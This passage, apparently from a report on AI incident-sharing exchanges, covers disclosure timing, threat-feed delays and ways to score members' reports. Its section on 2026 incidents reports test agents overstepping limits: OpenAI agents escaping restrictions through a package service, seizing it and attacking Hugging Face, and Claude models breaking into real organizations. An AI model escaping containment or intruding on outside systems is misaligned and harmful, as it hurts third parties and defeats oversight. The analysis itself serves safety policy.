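Early reports are often wrong or incomplete. Hugging Face, for example, published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, three days after the intrusion ended. The company did not yet know which model had carried out the attack, and was still assessing whether the attack had affected customers' data. According to Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company published a much fuller account on 27 July, later corrected the stated length of the attack and its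 description of the datasets, and on 30 July corrected what it had said about the outside parties involved.

These corrections are a weaker argument for waiting than they seem. The first notice made clear what the company didn't know and advised users to replace their access tokens. Users would lose little by doing so, even if the rest of the notice turned out to be wrong. Dubach considers the notice suitably cautious for what was known at the time.

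Whether to wait depends on how likely the finding is to be right, how much value the delay destroys, and how much harm a false alarm would do. If the finding has a probability p of being right, a correct report is worth V today, waiting for certainty would destroy a share d of that value, and a false alarm would cost the readers L, then reporting at once is better when

p × d × V > (1 − p) × L.

If V is 100 and the finding has a 70% chance of being right, a member that would need 10 days to be sure should report at once unless a false alarm would cause a loss of more than about 117. That threshold falls to about 30 if the member would need only two days, and to 12.5 if it would need 10 days but the finding has only a 20% chance of being right.

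A member can reduce the harm from a false alarm by saying how sure it is of the warning. Readers who know that a warning is unconfirmed can start with simple steps, such as checking a setting, and put off shutting anything down. So a member often has good reason to stay silent for a day or two while it checks, but seldom for the whole of a long investigation.

The other main reason to delay a report is that it could leak to attackers before the flaw is fixed. Security researchers usually handle this by telling the product's maker privately and publishing later. OpenAI follows this practice in its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, under which staff avoid posting flaws on public trackers by default. Google's security research team, Project Zero, normally gives a maker 90 days to release a fix, so the maker can't use an unfinished fix to justify keeping the flaw secret indefinitely.

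A developer waiting for a flaw to be fixed can justify withholding the method of attack, but often cannot justify withholding a warning. If its agent has escaped through a package service, the developer could tell the other members on the first day to disconnect that service from their test environments. Once the service's maker has repaired the flaw, the developer could explain how the agent escaped. Naming the service shows a skilled attacker where to look, so the developer may have good reason to warn only the members that run it.

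### What can others infer from a late report?

Economists who have studied why people might delay releasing news reach different conclusions about what the audience should infer from the delay. In *Not Only What but Also When* (2014), Ilan Guttman, Ilan Kremer and Andrzej Skrzypacz model a company manager who may learn up to two pieces of news over two periods and wants a high share price in both. He can prove any news he discloses, but investors don't know how much he has learned, or when.

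A manager with one middling piece of news may keep it to himself for a while because he can't take it back once he discloses it. If he then learns something better, he may prefer to disclose only that. Surprisingly, investors value the company more highly when he discloses a given piece of news late than when he discloses it early, even though how good the news is doesn't depend on when he learns it. The disclosed news is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from what investors believe about the piece he hasn't disclosed.

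Gabriele Gratton, Richard Holden and Anton Kolotilin came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *When to Drop a Bombshell* (2018). Their sender, who may be good or bad, wants to look good on a fixed date, such as an election day. Once the sender releases information, the public starts to examine it, and the longer they have, the more likely they are to learn the truth. A bad sender therefore prefers to release information shortly before the date. A good sender has less to fear from scrutiny, so an early release is a sign of honesty. The economists found support for this pattern in the timing of US presidential scandals and companies' initial public offerings.

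Suppose readers have a 10% chance each week of noticing that a report leaves out an embarrassing cause. If the report arrives 10 weeks before the exchange's December review of its members, readers have about a 65% chance of noticing the omission in time. If it arrives one week before, they have a 10% chance. In this example, waiting helps only a member that has left something out.

Incident reports seem closer to the model of Gratton, Holden and Kolotilin than to the managers' model, because other members can question a report and test its claims on their own systems, whereas the news in the managers' model needs no checking. An exchange might therefore look more closely at reports that arrive just before a membership review, or just before the sender launches a product or sells shares. But a report can come late for many honest reasons, and both models describe an audience judging the sender.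 The members of an exchange mostly want to know about the danger, so an early report is better for them whatever its timing suggests about the sender's character.

### Lags in security warnings

The best measurements of delay come from threat feeds, which are lists of indicators that security companies and volunteers send out continually. *Quality Evaluation of Cyber Threat Intelligence Feeds* (Griffioen, Booij and Doerr, 2020) followed 17 free feeds for 14 months and 7 more for 7 months. Most indicators had been active for at least 20 days before a feed listed them. If an indicator's value halved every 10 days from when it became active, it would have lost three-quarters of its value after 20 days.

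Paying for a feed does not necessarily solve the problem. *Can IOCs Impose Cost?* (Bouwman, Ethembabaoglu and colleagues, 2025) studied two leading commercial feeds. A partner organization searched nearly a year of records from government networks for the feeds' indicators, and the researchers counted activity in the 50 days before and after a vendor published each one. About 248,000 indicators appeared in the records, and 81% of them did not appear again after publication. Only 1.2% had all their activity after publication, when a customer could have caught it from the start.

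Activity peaked about 30 days before publication for one vendor, while the other vendor's typical indicator first appeared three days before publication and last appeared two days before it. However, only 893 of the indicators came from the faster vendor, partly because it mostly published file fingerprints, which are hard to spot in network traffic. Bouwman and colleagues also could not check whether each match was a real attack, and attackers may behave differently toward companies than toward governments. The researchers note that customers of the slower vendor could still find most of the attacks if they kept their records for at least 30 days.

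These lags run from the attackers' activity to publication, so they combine the time to discover, confirm and share. They don't show that anyone withheld a warning, and both vendors have a commercial reason to publish quickly. An exchange that finds a 30-day gap between an attack and a member's report should therefore not assume that the member held the report back.

Exchanges may be faster than vendors. In *A different cup of TI?* (2020), Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues compared two paid feeds and found that the few dozen indicators published by both took more than a month on average to get from one to the other. They also interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid feeds. One, who led a team at an oil and gas company, said he quite often heard things earlier from companies in his own sector. This is only one person's impression, but it is what one would hope for from an exchange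 whose members report what they see.

### Staged reporting in nuclear power

Nuclear operators reduce the conflict between speed and accuracy by reporting an event more than once. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which operators founded in 1989 after the Chernobyl accident, circulates event reports in confidence among its members. The International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency run a separate system through which national authorities exchange reports on events at nuclear plants. An authority can send a preliminary report if others need to know quickly, a main report once it has analyzed the causes, and a follow-up if it learns more. Because these reports pass through a national authority, they can reach foreign operators late even when the plant reported promptly.

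US law requires a nuclear plant to notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of an event within one, four or eight hours, depending on its type. For many events, the plant must also send a written report within 60 days of discovery. The first notice can be short because the operator has those 60 days to work out the cause.

A voluntary exchange can't inspect a plant or fine its operator, as the commission can, but it can still copy the two-step design. A member that has to send only a few lines on the first day also loses the excuse that it was too busy with repairs to write a report.

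### The AI incidents of 2026

The AI incidents that companies disclosed in 2026 show that the total delay can be misleading. Two of the companies published enough dates to separate its stages.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | 11 to 13 July | From April |
| Company discovers it | 19 July | 23 to 24 July |
| Company notifies organizations affected | 20 July | 27 July |
| Company tells the public | 21 July | 30 July |

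Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face that its models were behind the attack, counting from the start of the intrusion. According to dates OpenAI later published in its technical report, most of that time passed before the company noticed anything. Once it detected suspicious activity on 19 July, it acted fast, linking the activity to the attack and informing Hugging Face on 20 July.

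The count changes if it starts with OpenAI's earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the package service to exchange messages with other agents, and saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents' activity inside the research network, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, another alert led responders to discover that agents had taken control of the package service. OpenAI took the service offline, reported a flaw to its maker, JFrog, on 6 July, and resumed the tests on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face began four days later, after agents found another flaw in the same service.

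OpenAI acknowledges that some of these early signs could have triggered an earlier response, and says its incident response leaders did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages at the time. But employees had seen agents get past their restrictions, so OpenAI already had the finding. Other developers could have used a short warning in early July to check their own package services. The warning would have been a near-miss report, since no outside company was yet known to have been harmed.

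OpenAI's public account also came in stages. OpenAI (2026) described the findings in its first statement as preliminary. Three days later, according to Fortune (2026), AI executives were demanding more detail, and OpenAI was promising a technical report without giving a date. A week after the first statement, OpenAI (2026) added that its models had used exposed login details for four accounts on other services. The 37-page report followed on 26 August, along with a 91-page analysis by the research organizations METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI had asked the two organizations to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, as Fortune (2026) reported, so their analysis did not cover the earlier alerts.

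Nearly all of Anthropic's delay came before it discovered the incidents. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to examine its own tests, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic's Claude AI hacks three companies without authorization*. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet and found three cases in which a model had broken into a real organization's systems. Fortune (2026) reported that the earliest dated from April.

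Anthropic began the review on 23 July and had identified all three cases by the next day. It notified its testing partner and the three organizations on 27 July, after a weekend, but could reach only two of the organizations. The records of the April case had existed for about three months, but Anthropic found the case within two days once it had a reason to look. By the end of September, the company had reported a fourth case, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

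Anthropic's review is also the clearest example of how a prompt report can help a competitor. Three days after OpenAI's first statement, Anthropic had found failures of its own that it might otherwise have missed for months. A warning from OpenAI in early July could have started that search about two weeks sooner.

In September, after a press report, Google confirmed an incident from May. Without the date of discovery, we can't tell how much of the roughly four-month gap passed before Google noticed the incident and how much passed afterward. In a case involving a Medicare portal, the access took place in June, the developer learned of it in August, and the government heard about it on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days after the developer did. Some of that time may have gone into confirming what the agent had done.

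The dates of public disclosures don't show what companies told one another in private. JFrog knew about one of the flaws in its package service 15 days before OpenAI's first public statement. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may also have warned one another earlier through the Frontier Model Forum. The dates are therefore evidence of how long the public waited, but only weakly of free-riding.

### SAFE's proposed deadlines

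The SAFE draft would set deadlines. According to Axios, members would notify affected organizations as soon as possible, send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days when appropriate, and give an update on repairs within 90 days. Cybersecurity Dive also reports a 72-hour limit for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data.

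Four business days usually means four to six calendar days. In the example where value halves every 10 days, a report that meets this deadline is still worth between 66 and 76, while the preliminary report is worth 12.5 to a member of the public who waits 30 days for it. The confidential report is therefore far more useful for preventing a repeat than the published one, although the published report also reaches organizations outside the exchange.

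The exchange can also lose much of this value through its own delays. If a report reaches SAFE after 6 days and analysts spend another 14 removing names and looking for patterns, the other members receive it on day 20, when it is worth 25. An exchange that sets deadlines for its members also needs one for its own staff. It could also send members a short warning before the analysis is complete.

A deadline can also discourage a member that has missed it from reporting at all. If the exchange penalizes late reports but can't detect missing ones, a member that discovers on day 10 that it should have reported on day 4 is better off not reporting. The exchange can avoid this by recording the delay but not penalizing it, at least the first few times.

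OpenAI and Anthropic would both have met the four-day deadline if it had run from the day they discovered their incidents. OpenAI discovered its incident on Sunday 19 July, so its report would have been due on Thursday 23 July, two days after its public statement. Anthropic identified its three cases by Friday 24 July, so its report would have been due on Thursday 30 July, the day it went public.

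If the reporting period had instead started with OpenAI's alert on 5 July, the report would have been due on 9 July, two days before the attack on Hugging Face began. It is debatable whether the 5 July event would have counted as a reportable near miss, because the agents had taken over OpenAI's own service. Even a report sent on 9 July would have given Hugging Face only two days to prepare for an attack that nobody yet expected, which might not have been enough.

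## Scoring the reports that members send

An exchange that only counts reports can spot a member that sends none, but not one whose reports are trivial, stripped of detail or months late, because each still adds one to the count. The exchange has to judge what is in the reports to tell good ones from poor ones. Researchers have proposed several formulas for doing this, nearly all for indicators, which are short, numerous and fairly easy to check.

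### Four measures of quality

In *Beyond Free Riding* (2017), Al-Ibrahim, Mohaisen and colleagues designed a score to expose free-riders. They pointed out that security software generates many raw events, and that a member can look generous by forwarding these without doing any work on them. Their score, "quality of indicators", combines four measures. In their main example, members send one another malicious files, each with a label naming its malware family.

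| Measure | What it captures | How the exchange calculates it |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Whether the labels are right | The share of the member's labels that match the exchange's own answer |
| Relevance | Whether other members care about the threat | Each malware family has a weight, and the score averages the weights of the member's files |
| Utility | How much a label tells the reader | Each type of label has a weight, and the score averages the weights of the member's labels |
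| Uniqueness | Whether the file adds anything | The share of the member's files that no other member has sent |

The overall score is a weighted sum:

quality = w₁ × correctness + w₂ × relevance + w₃ × utility + w₄ × uniqueness,

where the four weights add up to 1. Suppose all four measures run from 0 to 1 and each has a weight of 0.25. A member with 0.9 for correctness, 0.5 for relevance, 0.6 for utility and 0.2 for uniqueness then scores 0.55.

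Under the uniqueness rule, if a second member later sends the same file, it stops counting as unique for the first member, even though the first member's warning was new when it arrived. The exchange could avoid this by crediting whichever member sent the file first.

A weighted sum also lets a member offset a very low score on one measure with a good score on another. A member that sent harmless files with random labels would get almost nothing for correctness but full marks for uniqueness, since nobody else would have sent those files.

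### Checking a label

To measure correctness, the exchange needs the right labels. It starts with a reference dataset, a collection of files whose families experts have checked, often by hand. But members will send files not in the collection, so the exchange also trains a classifier, a program that predicts which family a new file belongs to.

The classifier describes each file by a list of numbers, such as its size and how many changes it makes to the computer's settings. It averages these numbers over all the reference files in a family to get the family's typical file, or centroid, and assigns a new file to the family with the nearest centroid. If one family's typical file makes 10 changes to the settings and another's makes 20, the classifier assigns a file that makes 13 to the first family, other things being equal. A member gets 1 for that file if it chose the first family and 0 if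 it chose the second. The member's correctness is the average of these scores over all its files.

With many features, the classifier chooses the family i that has the smallest value of

(x − μᵢ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μᵢ) − 2 log πᵢ.

x is the new file's list of numbers, and μᵢ is the centroid of family i. Σ describes how much the features vary and how they vary together, so a difference counts for less in a feature that varies a lot. πᵢ is the share of files that belong to family i, so the last term favors common families.

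The method counts the classifier's mistakes against the member. If the classifier mislabels 5% of files, a member with perfect labels scores about 0.95. Al-Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that several assessors could each score a file and settle disagreements by majority vote. This would help if one assessor were biased, but not if all of them had learned from the same faulty reference data.

### The test on antivirus vendors

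Al-Ibrahim and colleagues tested the method on antivirus vendors instead of members of an exchange. They used labels from VirusTotal, a website that runs each uploaded file through many vendors' scanners. The test covered 12,187 files from 11 malware families, collected for an earlier study between mid-2011 and mid-2013. Just over half belonged to families that attackers use to overload websites with traffic. A quarter were targeted malware, made to spy on particular governments, companies or other organizations, and the rest were trojans such as Zeus, which steals banking passwords.

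For relevance, the researchers gave targeted malware a weight of 5, trojans 3 and website-flooding malware 1. For utility, they gave 5 to a label with the malware family's usual name, 2 to a generic label such as "trojan" and 1 to an uninformative label such as "suspicious".

Ranking vendors by quality gave very different results from ranking them by volume. Some vendors with very high volume, including vendors 11, 18 and 20 in the anonymized results, had quality scores close to zero. Others, such as vendors 14, 57 and 58, scored high on quality but 15 to 75 percent lower on volume. Only a few vendors stood out for correctness, with scores from the 80s to the high 90s out of 100. Al-Ibrahim and colleagues describe the high-volume, low-quality vendors as possible free riders.

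How much this result means depends partly on the weights, which the researchers chose themselves. Imagine one vendor that correctly labels every website-flooding file and nothing else, and another that does the same for targeted malware. Each vendor's relevance, as a share of the highest possible score, would be:

| | All families count equally | The researchers' weights |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor that knows only website-flooding malware | 54% | 22% |
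| Vendor that knows only targeted malware | 25% | 52% |

A defense ministry would probably prefer the researchers' weights, while an online shop that attackers keep knocking offline might reverse them. The exchange therefore has to decide whose needs the weights should reflect before it can judge which member contributes more.

The combined score in the test also left out uniqueness and timeliness, two of the qualities that matter most for free-riding. The researchers did not evaluate uniqueness, which they considered trivial to assess, and they had no score for timeliness, though they called it very important. The measures they used also overlapped, since an incorrect label received zero for relevance too, and one mistake therefore counted twice.

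A more basic problem is that an antivirus label is not a report to an exchange. A vendor sells a product that blocks harmful files, and the product works equally well whether it calls a file "Avzhan" or "Trojan.Win32.ServStart", a name that describes only what the file does. Labels from a vendor with a near-zero score would be of little use to someone who needed to know the family, but the vendor may have had no better ones and had not promised them to other vendors. The test shows that volume is a poor guide to quality, but not that any vendor was free-riding.

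Park, Alasmary and colleagues published a shorter version, *QOI*, with the same malware families and weights. They again found vendors with low quality and higher volume, but gave different vendor numbers as examples. The two papers share data and several researchers, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

### What larger feeds add

Li, Dunn and colleagues compared threat feeds on a much larger scale in *Reading the Tea Leaves* (2019), following 47 feeds of suspicious internet addresses and 8 feeds of file fingerprints for nearly eight months. Some feeds were public, some were commercial, and others came from contributors to Facebook's ThreatExchange, a closed platform where hundreds of companies and organizations share threat data.

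The researchers measured each threat feed's volume, how many of its indicators were missing from a given second feed, and how many appeared in no other feed. They also measured delay, accuracy, and coverage, which is the share of all relevant threats that a feed lists. Large feeds were not consistently better. One feed of addresses used to probe the internet for weaknesses had about 6,000 entries, but it was no slower to list threats than several feeds that added more than ten times that number each day. Volume was not strongly related to the rate of false alarms, and a feed that did well on one measure did not reliably do well on another.

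Of the addresses that feeds reported for probing, 73% appeared in only one feed, as did over 97% of those reported for malware, botnets, exploits and spam. When nearly every indicator is unique, uniqueness does little to show which contributor is more valuable. An indicator can also be unique because it is wrong. Some feeds listed addresses belonging to GitHub and Dropbox, which many companies use every day.

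A low uniqueness score is also hard to interpret. One small feed of addresses used to guess passwords shared 93% of its entries with a much larger feed, which had listed 88% of the shared addresses first. The small feed may have copied those addresses, detected the same attackers a little later, or done some of both. Because of this ambiguity, Li and colleagues could not determine which feeds copied.

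Nobody has a complete list of the internet's attackers, so the researchers estimated accuracy and coverage indirectly. For accuracy, they collected addresses that should not appear in most feeds, such as those of popular websites and addresses that could not have received traffic. This test finds some false alarms but can't show that the remaining entries are right. For coverage, they used a network of over 16 million mostly unused addresses. Almost nobody has a legitimate reason to contact these, so traffic to them reveals who is probing the internet at random. In three months the network recorded 20.7 million probing addresses, and all the relevant feeds together listed less than 2% of them.

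Any method that checks reports against a reference dataset could give a member a low score for correctness because it was the first to report a new danger. Facebook's platform supplied by far the largest feed of file fingerprints, and more than 99.99% of its fingerprints appeared in no other feed. About half of a random sample of these were files that VirusTotal had on record but that none of its scanners flagged as malicious. Those entries could be mistakes, but Li and colleagues suggest that they may be threats aimed specifically at Facebook, such as harmful browser extensions, which antivirus vendors have little reason to look for.

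### Later scoring frameworks

An exchange can avoid needing a reference dataset by comparing sources with one another. In *A Quantitative Evaluation of Trust in the Quality of Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Schaberreiter, Kupfersberger and colleagues treat a fixed group of sources as if it held all the world's threat information. They compare each new message with what the other sources have supplied, checking, for instance, how original and how early it is, and regularly update a trust score for every source. This lets an exchange start scoring without training a classifier, and notice when a good source gets worse. But the comparison can't reveal a danger that every source misses.

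One of their measures, "extensiveness", is based on how many optional fields a source fills in. In the standard format for sharing threat data, a record that someone has seen a threat has five optional fields, including when they first and last saw it, how often and where. Counting completed fields is easy and would reveal a member that habitually leaves them blank, but not one that fills them with empty phrases.

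Schlette, Böhm and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and visualizing cyber threat intelligence quality*, developed nine quality measures with the help of security practitioners. Readers can weight each measure with a slider, so a hospital and a power company can rank the same reports differently. This suits readers, but the exchange can't use it to determine which member contributes more unless it also decides how to combine readers' preferences.

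When there are statistics on how fast information goes out of date, Schlette and colleagues calculate timeliness as e^(−decline × age). With a decline of about 0.069 a day, timeliness halves every ten days, as a report's value did in the earlier example. They let the decline differ by type of information, since attackers change their files often while facts about the attackers may stay true for years. However, they measure age from when someone last modified the record, so a member that discovered an attack in March and filed its report in November would get full marks for timeliness on the day it filed. To detect late contributions, an exchange has to ask for the date of discovery.

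Another of the nine measures uses software to find subjective language, so a phrase such as "I suppose" would lower the score. This could do real harm in a safety exchange, because a member that warns the others early should say how sure it is, but could improve its score by sounding certain.

It is unclear how much attention users of threat information would give these numbers. The 14 professionals whom Bouwman and colleagues interviewed for their 2020 study mostly judged paid feeds informally, and cared more about saving analysts' time than detecting as many threats as possible. None of the measures above captures the time a report saves or wastes.

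More recent work gives users a larger part in the scoring. For *Share and benefit*, Reittinger, Grill and Pernul (2026) interviewed 15 security professionals and built a trial platform with a reputation system, suggested prices and payments for reports. A price is a kind of score, because a buyer has to decide whether a report is worth the money. In 14 test sessions, participants said they would be more willing to share, but 11 of them had also taken part in the interviews that shaped the platform. Privacy constraints prevented the researchers from observing a community using it for several months, as they had hoped, so they could not see whether the scores matched how useful the reports were.

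### Scoring four members

A small example shows how a score can change the ranking of members, and how much depends on choices that look technical. Suppose an exchange calculates

score = reports × share new × usable detail × 2^(−delay ÷ 10 days).

"Share new" is the proportion of reports that tell the others something they didn't know, and "usable detail" runs from 0 for none to 1 for everything a reader needs. The last factor halves the score for every ten days of delay. Four members have the following records for the year:

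| Member | Reports | Share new | Usable detail | Delay | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 5% | 0.2 | None | 2.0 |
| B | 6 | 100% | 0.9 | 5 days | 3.8 |
| C | 6 | 100% | 0.9 | 40 days | 0.34 |
| D | 6 | 100% | 0.1 | 5 days | 0.42 |

Member A sends mostly trivial reports. C sends the same reports as B but five weeks later, and D sends them on time but with most of the detail removed. If the exchange counts reports, A leads by a wide margin and B, C and D tie. If it uses the score, B leads.

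The order changes easily when the exchange changes the formula:

| Change to the formula | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 3.8 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Value halves every 2 days | 2.0 | 0.95 | Almost 0 | 0.11 |
| Value halves every 180 days | 2.0 | 5.3 | 4.6 | 0.59 |
| A repeated report counts a tenth as much as a new one | 5.8 | 3.8 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Average of newness, detail and promptness, ignoring volume | 0.42 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

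A two-day half-life, which might suit malicious addresses, puts A first. A 180-day half-life, which might suit design flaws, moves C from last place to second. A also overtakes B if a repeated report earns more than about 5% of the credit for a new one, because A sends 190 repeats. Some credit seems fair, though, since a second sighting has some value.

The last row uses an average instead of multiplication, as in the weighted sum of Al-Ibrahim and colleagues. A drops to last place, and D scores 0.60, not far behind B, although D's reports are nearly useless. Averaging lets D's reports make up for missing detail by being new and prompt. Multiplication prevents this, which seems right here because a reader can't use a report that lacks the necessary detail, however promptly it arrives.

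None of these versions subtracts the cost of readers' time. In earlier examples, a useful report was worth $2,000 to each recipient, and reading any report cost the recipient $50. If a score of 1 stands for one such useful report, A's reports are worth $4,000 to a reader but cost $10,000 to read, a net loss of $6,000. B's reports bring a net gain of about $7,300, D's about $550 and C's about $375, so A is the only member whose reports leave the others worse off.

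The exchange should also score each report separately before adding up the results. The formula above multiplies averages, so it assumes that A's ten new reports are, on average, as detailed as its 190 repeats. If the new reports were complete and the repeats were even less detailed, A's average for detail could still be 0.2, but the new reports would be worth 10 points, far more than B's. If the new reports contained no detail, they would be worth nothing.

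Even an accurate score describes only the reports a member sends. B might have had six incidents and reported them all, or it might have had 60 and reported only the six least embarrassing. D's low score may have an innocent cause, such as a court order.

### Readers' ratings and records of action

The example takes the share of new reports and the amount of usable detail as given. For malware labels, an exchange can estimate similar quantities from a reference dataset. For most other reports, nobody has the right answers, so the exchange has to rely on how its members use the reports and what they think of them.

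Asking readers for a rating is the simplest method. Schlette and colleagues let users give one to five stars to both a report and its publisher, and display the number of ratings next to the average. The number matters because a report with a single five-star rating has a higher average than one with 12 ratings that average 4.6. A common correction is to add a few imaginary middling ratings to each report. With five extra ratings of three stars, the first report's average becomes 3.3 and the second's 4.1.

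Readers can judge whether a report told them anything new and whether they could use it. But they may score a well-written report highly without noticing that it omits the real cause, and they don't know how long the sender waited unless the report includes the date of discovery. In a small exchange, members that know who sent a report may also score a rival too low or a friend too high.

A record of which reports led to action is harder to influence, because acting takes effort. After each report, the exchange could ask members whether they searched their logs, changed a setting or repaired something, and what they found. Schlette and colleagues suggest comparing how many times users open a report with how many users take protective steps because of it. If 12 members open a report and three change a setting, the rate of action is 25%.

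Anthropic's review of its own tests after OpenAI's first disclosure would look impressive in such a record because it uncovered three break-ins that Anthropic had not known about. The Automated Indicator Sharing program would look much worse, at least to the agency that found only two or three useful indicators among 11,447.

An action rate can mislead too. A false alarm may cause every reader to act, so the exchange has to check whether the action was justified. A report on a flaw that most members had already fixed would score low, even if it saved the one member that hadn't. Members may also be unwilling to admit that they acted, because doing so reveals that they had the same weakness. Li and colleagues considered measuring how feeds affect a company's operations and exposure to risk, but concluded that this would require close access to how companies work, which outside researchers don't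 have. An exchange's own staff are more likely to get that access.

### Rewarding honest ratings

A member has little reason to rate reports carefully when nobody can check its ratings. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005), Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction, a way to reward honest ratings without knowing the correct ones. The exchange uses one member's rating to forecast a second member's rating of the same report, and pays the first member according to how accurate the forecast is.

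Suppose half of all reports are useful. A reader recognizes a useful report as useful 80% of the time, and mistakes a useless one for useful 20% of the time. If one reader finds a report useful, the chance that a second will too is 68%. If the first finds it useless, the chance is 32%. The exchange knows these figures, so when the first reader answers "useful" it forecasts a 68% chance that the second will agree. It then pays the first reader

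$100 × (1 − error²),

where the error is the gap between the forecast and the second reader's answer, with "useful" as 1 and "useless" as 0.

A reader that finds the report useful and says so expects about $78 if the second reader is honest. If the first reader lies and answers "useless", the exchange makes the wrong forecast and that reader expects only about $65. The same holds for a reader that finds the report useless. Each reader therefore does best by telling the truth as long as the others do.

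The weakness is that readers can earn even more by agreeing on an answer. If everyone always answers "useful", the forecast is 68% and the second reader's answer is always 1, so each earns about $90 without opening a report. Members of an exchange know one another and talk regularly, so they could easily agree to do this, or drift into it without discussion. *Trick or Treat* (2014), by Xi Alice Gao and colleagues, describes an online experiment that tested a version of peer prediction. Participants paid this way often settled on uninformative answers, whereas most of those who weren't were consistently truthful.

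An exchange can make collusion harder by choosing the second reader at random and having its own analysts read a few reports to check whether the ratings make sense. But it would still need to know roughly how often reports are useful and how often honest readers agree, and a new exchange has no such figures. The method also works less well when readers' knowledge differs, because a specialist who notices a flaw that everyone else misses will often honestly disagree with them.

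### From indicators to incident reports

The formulas above were designed for indicators or for data in a standard format, but an exchange for AI developers would receive a few long accounts, like the one Larkhill's engineers wrote about the clinic. The smallest malware family in the antivirus test had 333 files. If 20 members each sent one report a year, the exchange would need almost 17 years to collect that many, even if every incident were of the same kind. It therefore couldn't train a classifier as Al-Ibrahim and colleagues did.

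Correctness also has to be judged differently for these reports than for malware indicators. Anyone can check whether a file's fingerprint belongs to known malware. But Larkhill's report may be true even if another developer repeats the test on its own agent and that agent never loses the instruction, because the two agents differ. It is more practical to check whether the records attached to a report, such as the agent's log, support its account. Two analysts could do this for one report in an afternoon, though not for a million indicators.

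Scoring uniqueness also needs human judgment. Schlette and colleagues recommend software that compares the wording of reports to find duplicates. Two developers might describe the same lost instruction in different words, and the software would treat both reports as new. It might also treat two unrelated incidents as duplicates because both companies' lawyers used the same template. An analyst would have to compare the causes of the incidents.

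Measures of how complete a report is can favor brief reports over detailed ones. Schlette and colleagues count the links between the items in a report, such as an attacker and the malware it used, and divide by the number of possible links. A report with four items and three links scores 3 out of 6, or 0.5. One that follows a chain of 20 items with 19 links scores 19 out of 190, or 0.1. A long, careful, step-by-step account of an accident would therefore score lower than a brief one. The researchers call the measure simplistic and say it needs more work.

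A better test of detail is to score each report by the share of the four causal questions suggested earlier, from what failed to what stopped the harm, that a reader can answer from the report alone. The engineers' version of Larkhill's report would score 1 and the lawyers' version 0. The exchange could have two people answer the questions independently and compare their answers, so that the score depends less on one reader's opinion.

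Relevance is easier to transfer. Members can list the kinds of systems they run, and the exchange can count how many of them a report affects. If 15 of 20 members use a package service, a report of a flaw in it is relevant to those 15. The lists may be sensitive, so some members might give them only to the exchange's staff.

Timeliness can also be scored for findings about AI agents if reports include the date of discovery, but nobody yet knows how fast these findings lose value. Among the four members, the choice between a short and a long half-life can move a late reporter from last place to second. The exchange could start by guessing a half-life for each type of finding, then correct it by asking members when they learned of the same problem from another source.

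Records of action may work better for incident reports than for indicators. With 20 reports a year and 19 readers for each, the exchange would have to collect 380 answers a year, which would take members about 32 hours in total at five minutes an answer. Nobody could ask the same question about each of the 4.4 million indicators that the government's program shared in 2018.

Scores based on few reports are less certain. Suppose a reader's grade for detail, on a scale from 0 to 1, typically misses the true value by about 0.2, and the errors are independent. If two members have sent six reports each, their averages must differ by about 0.23 for the exchange to be reasonably confident that the difference is real. With 200 reports each, a gap of 0.04 is enough. An exchange could reliably tell B from D, whose grades are 0.9 and 0.1, but a ranking of 20 members who all score between 0.6 and 0.8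 would be mostly noise. The exchange would do better to sort those members into two or three broad groups and tell each one which questions its reports left unanswered.

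## Estimating what members never report

Suppose a developer has ten incidents in a year. Nine are minor, and a report of each is worth 1 point to the other members. The tenth, an escape from a test environment, is worth 50. If the developer reports the nine promptly and in full but withholds the tenth, every report it sends gets the highest score. It has shared 90% of its incidents but only about 15% of their value (9 of 59 points). The scores can't show this gap because they only measure the reports that members send.

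The exchange does not know a developer's coverage, which is the share of its reportable incidents that the developer reports. The exchange can count the reports, but to count the incidents it needs a second source of information about the developer, because a developer that reports nothing may have had no incidents or may have withheld them.

The simplest method is to find a list of a member's incidents compiled by someone else and check how many of them the member reported. If court records, newspapers and customers have revealed ten incidents at a company, and the exchange received reports of three of them, the company reported about 30% of incidents of that kind. The list has to cover the same period as the reports and use the same definition of an incident.

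The exchange's staff also need to know who sent each report. The chemical industry's center destroys that information, so it couldn't make the comparison later. Heavily sanitized reports are hard to match too. The lawyers' version of Larkhill's report, about an agent that exceeded its instructions during the first quarter, might fit half a dozen incidents.

Low coverage doesn't by itself show that a member is free-riding. If a developer notices half of its incidents and reports 40% of those, its coverage is 20%. Only the 40% reflects its willingness to share. To separate detection from reporting, the exchange would need to know which incidents the developer's employees had discovered.

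### Staff reports and patients' records

The best measurements of coverage come from hospitals, which keep records on every patient whether or not staff report a mistake. Researchers can read the records, list what went wrong, and check how much of it staff reported.

In *Sensitivity of Routine System for Reporting Patient Safety Incidents in an NHS Hospital* (2007), Ali Baba-Akbari Sari and colleagues compared patients' notes with staff reports at a large English hospital. They found 270 incidents only in the notes, 21 only in the reports, and 33 in both. Incidents had harmed patients in 110 admissions. All 110 were identifiable from the notes, but staff had reported only six.

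Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, compared three methods of detecting harm to patients at three US hospitals. Chart reviews by two or three hospital employees found 354 harmful events, automated indicators found 35, and voluntary staff reports found four, according to California Healthline's *Hospital Errors 10 Times Higher Than Previously Estimated, Study Finds*. Staff reported none of the deaths and none of the 14 cases in which a patient needed life-saving treatment, according to American Medical News (2011).

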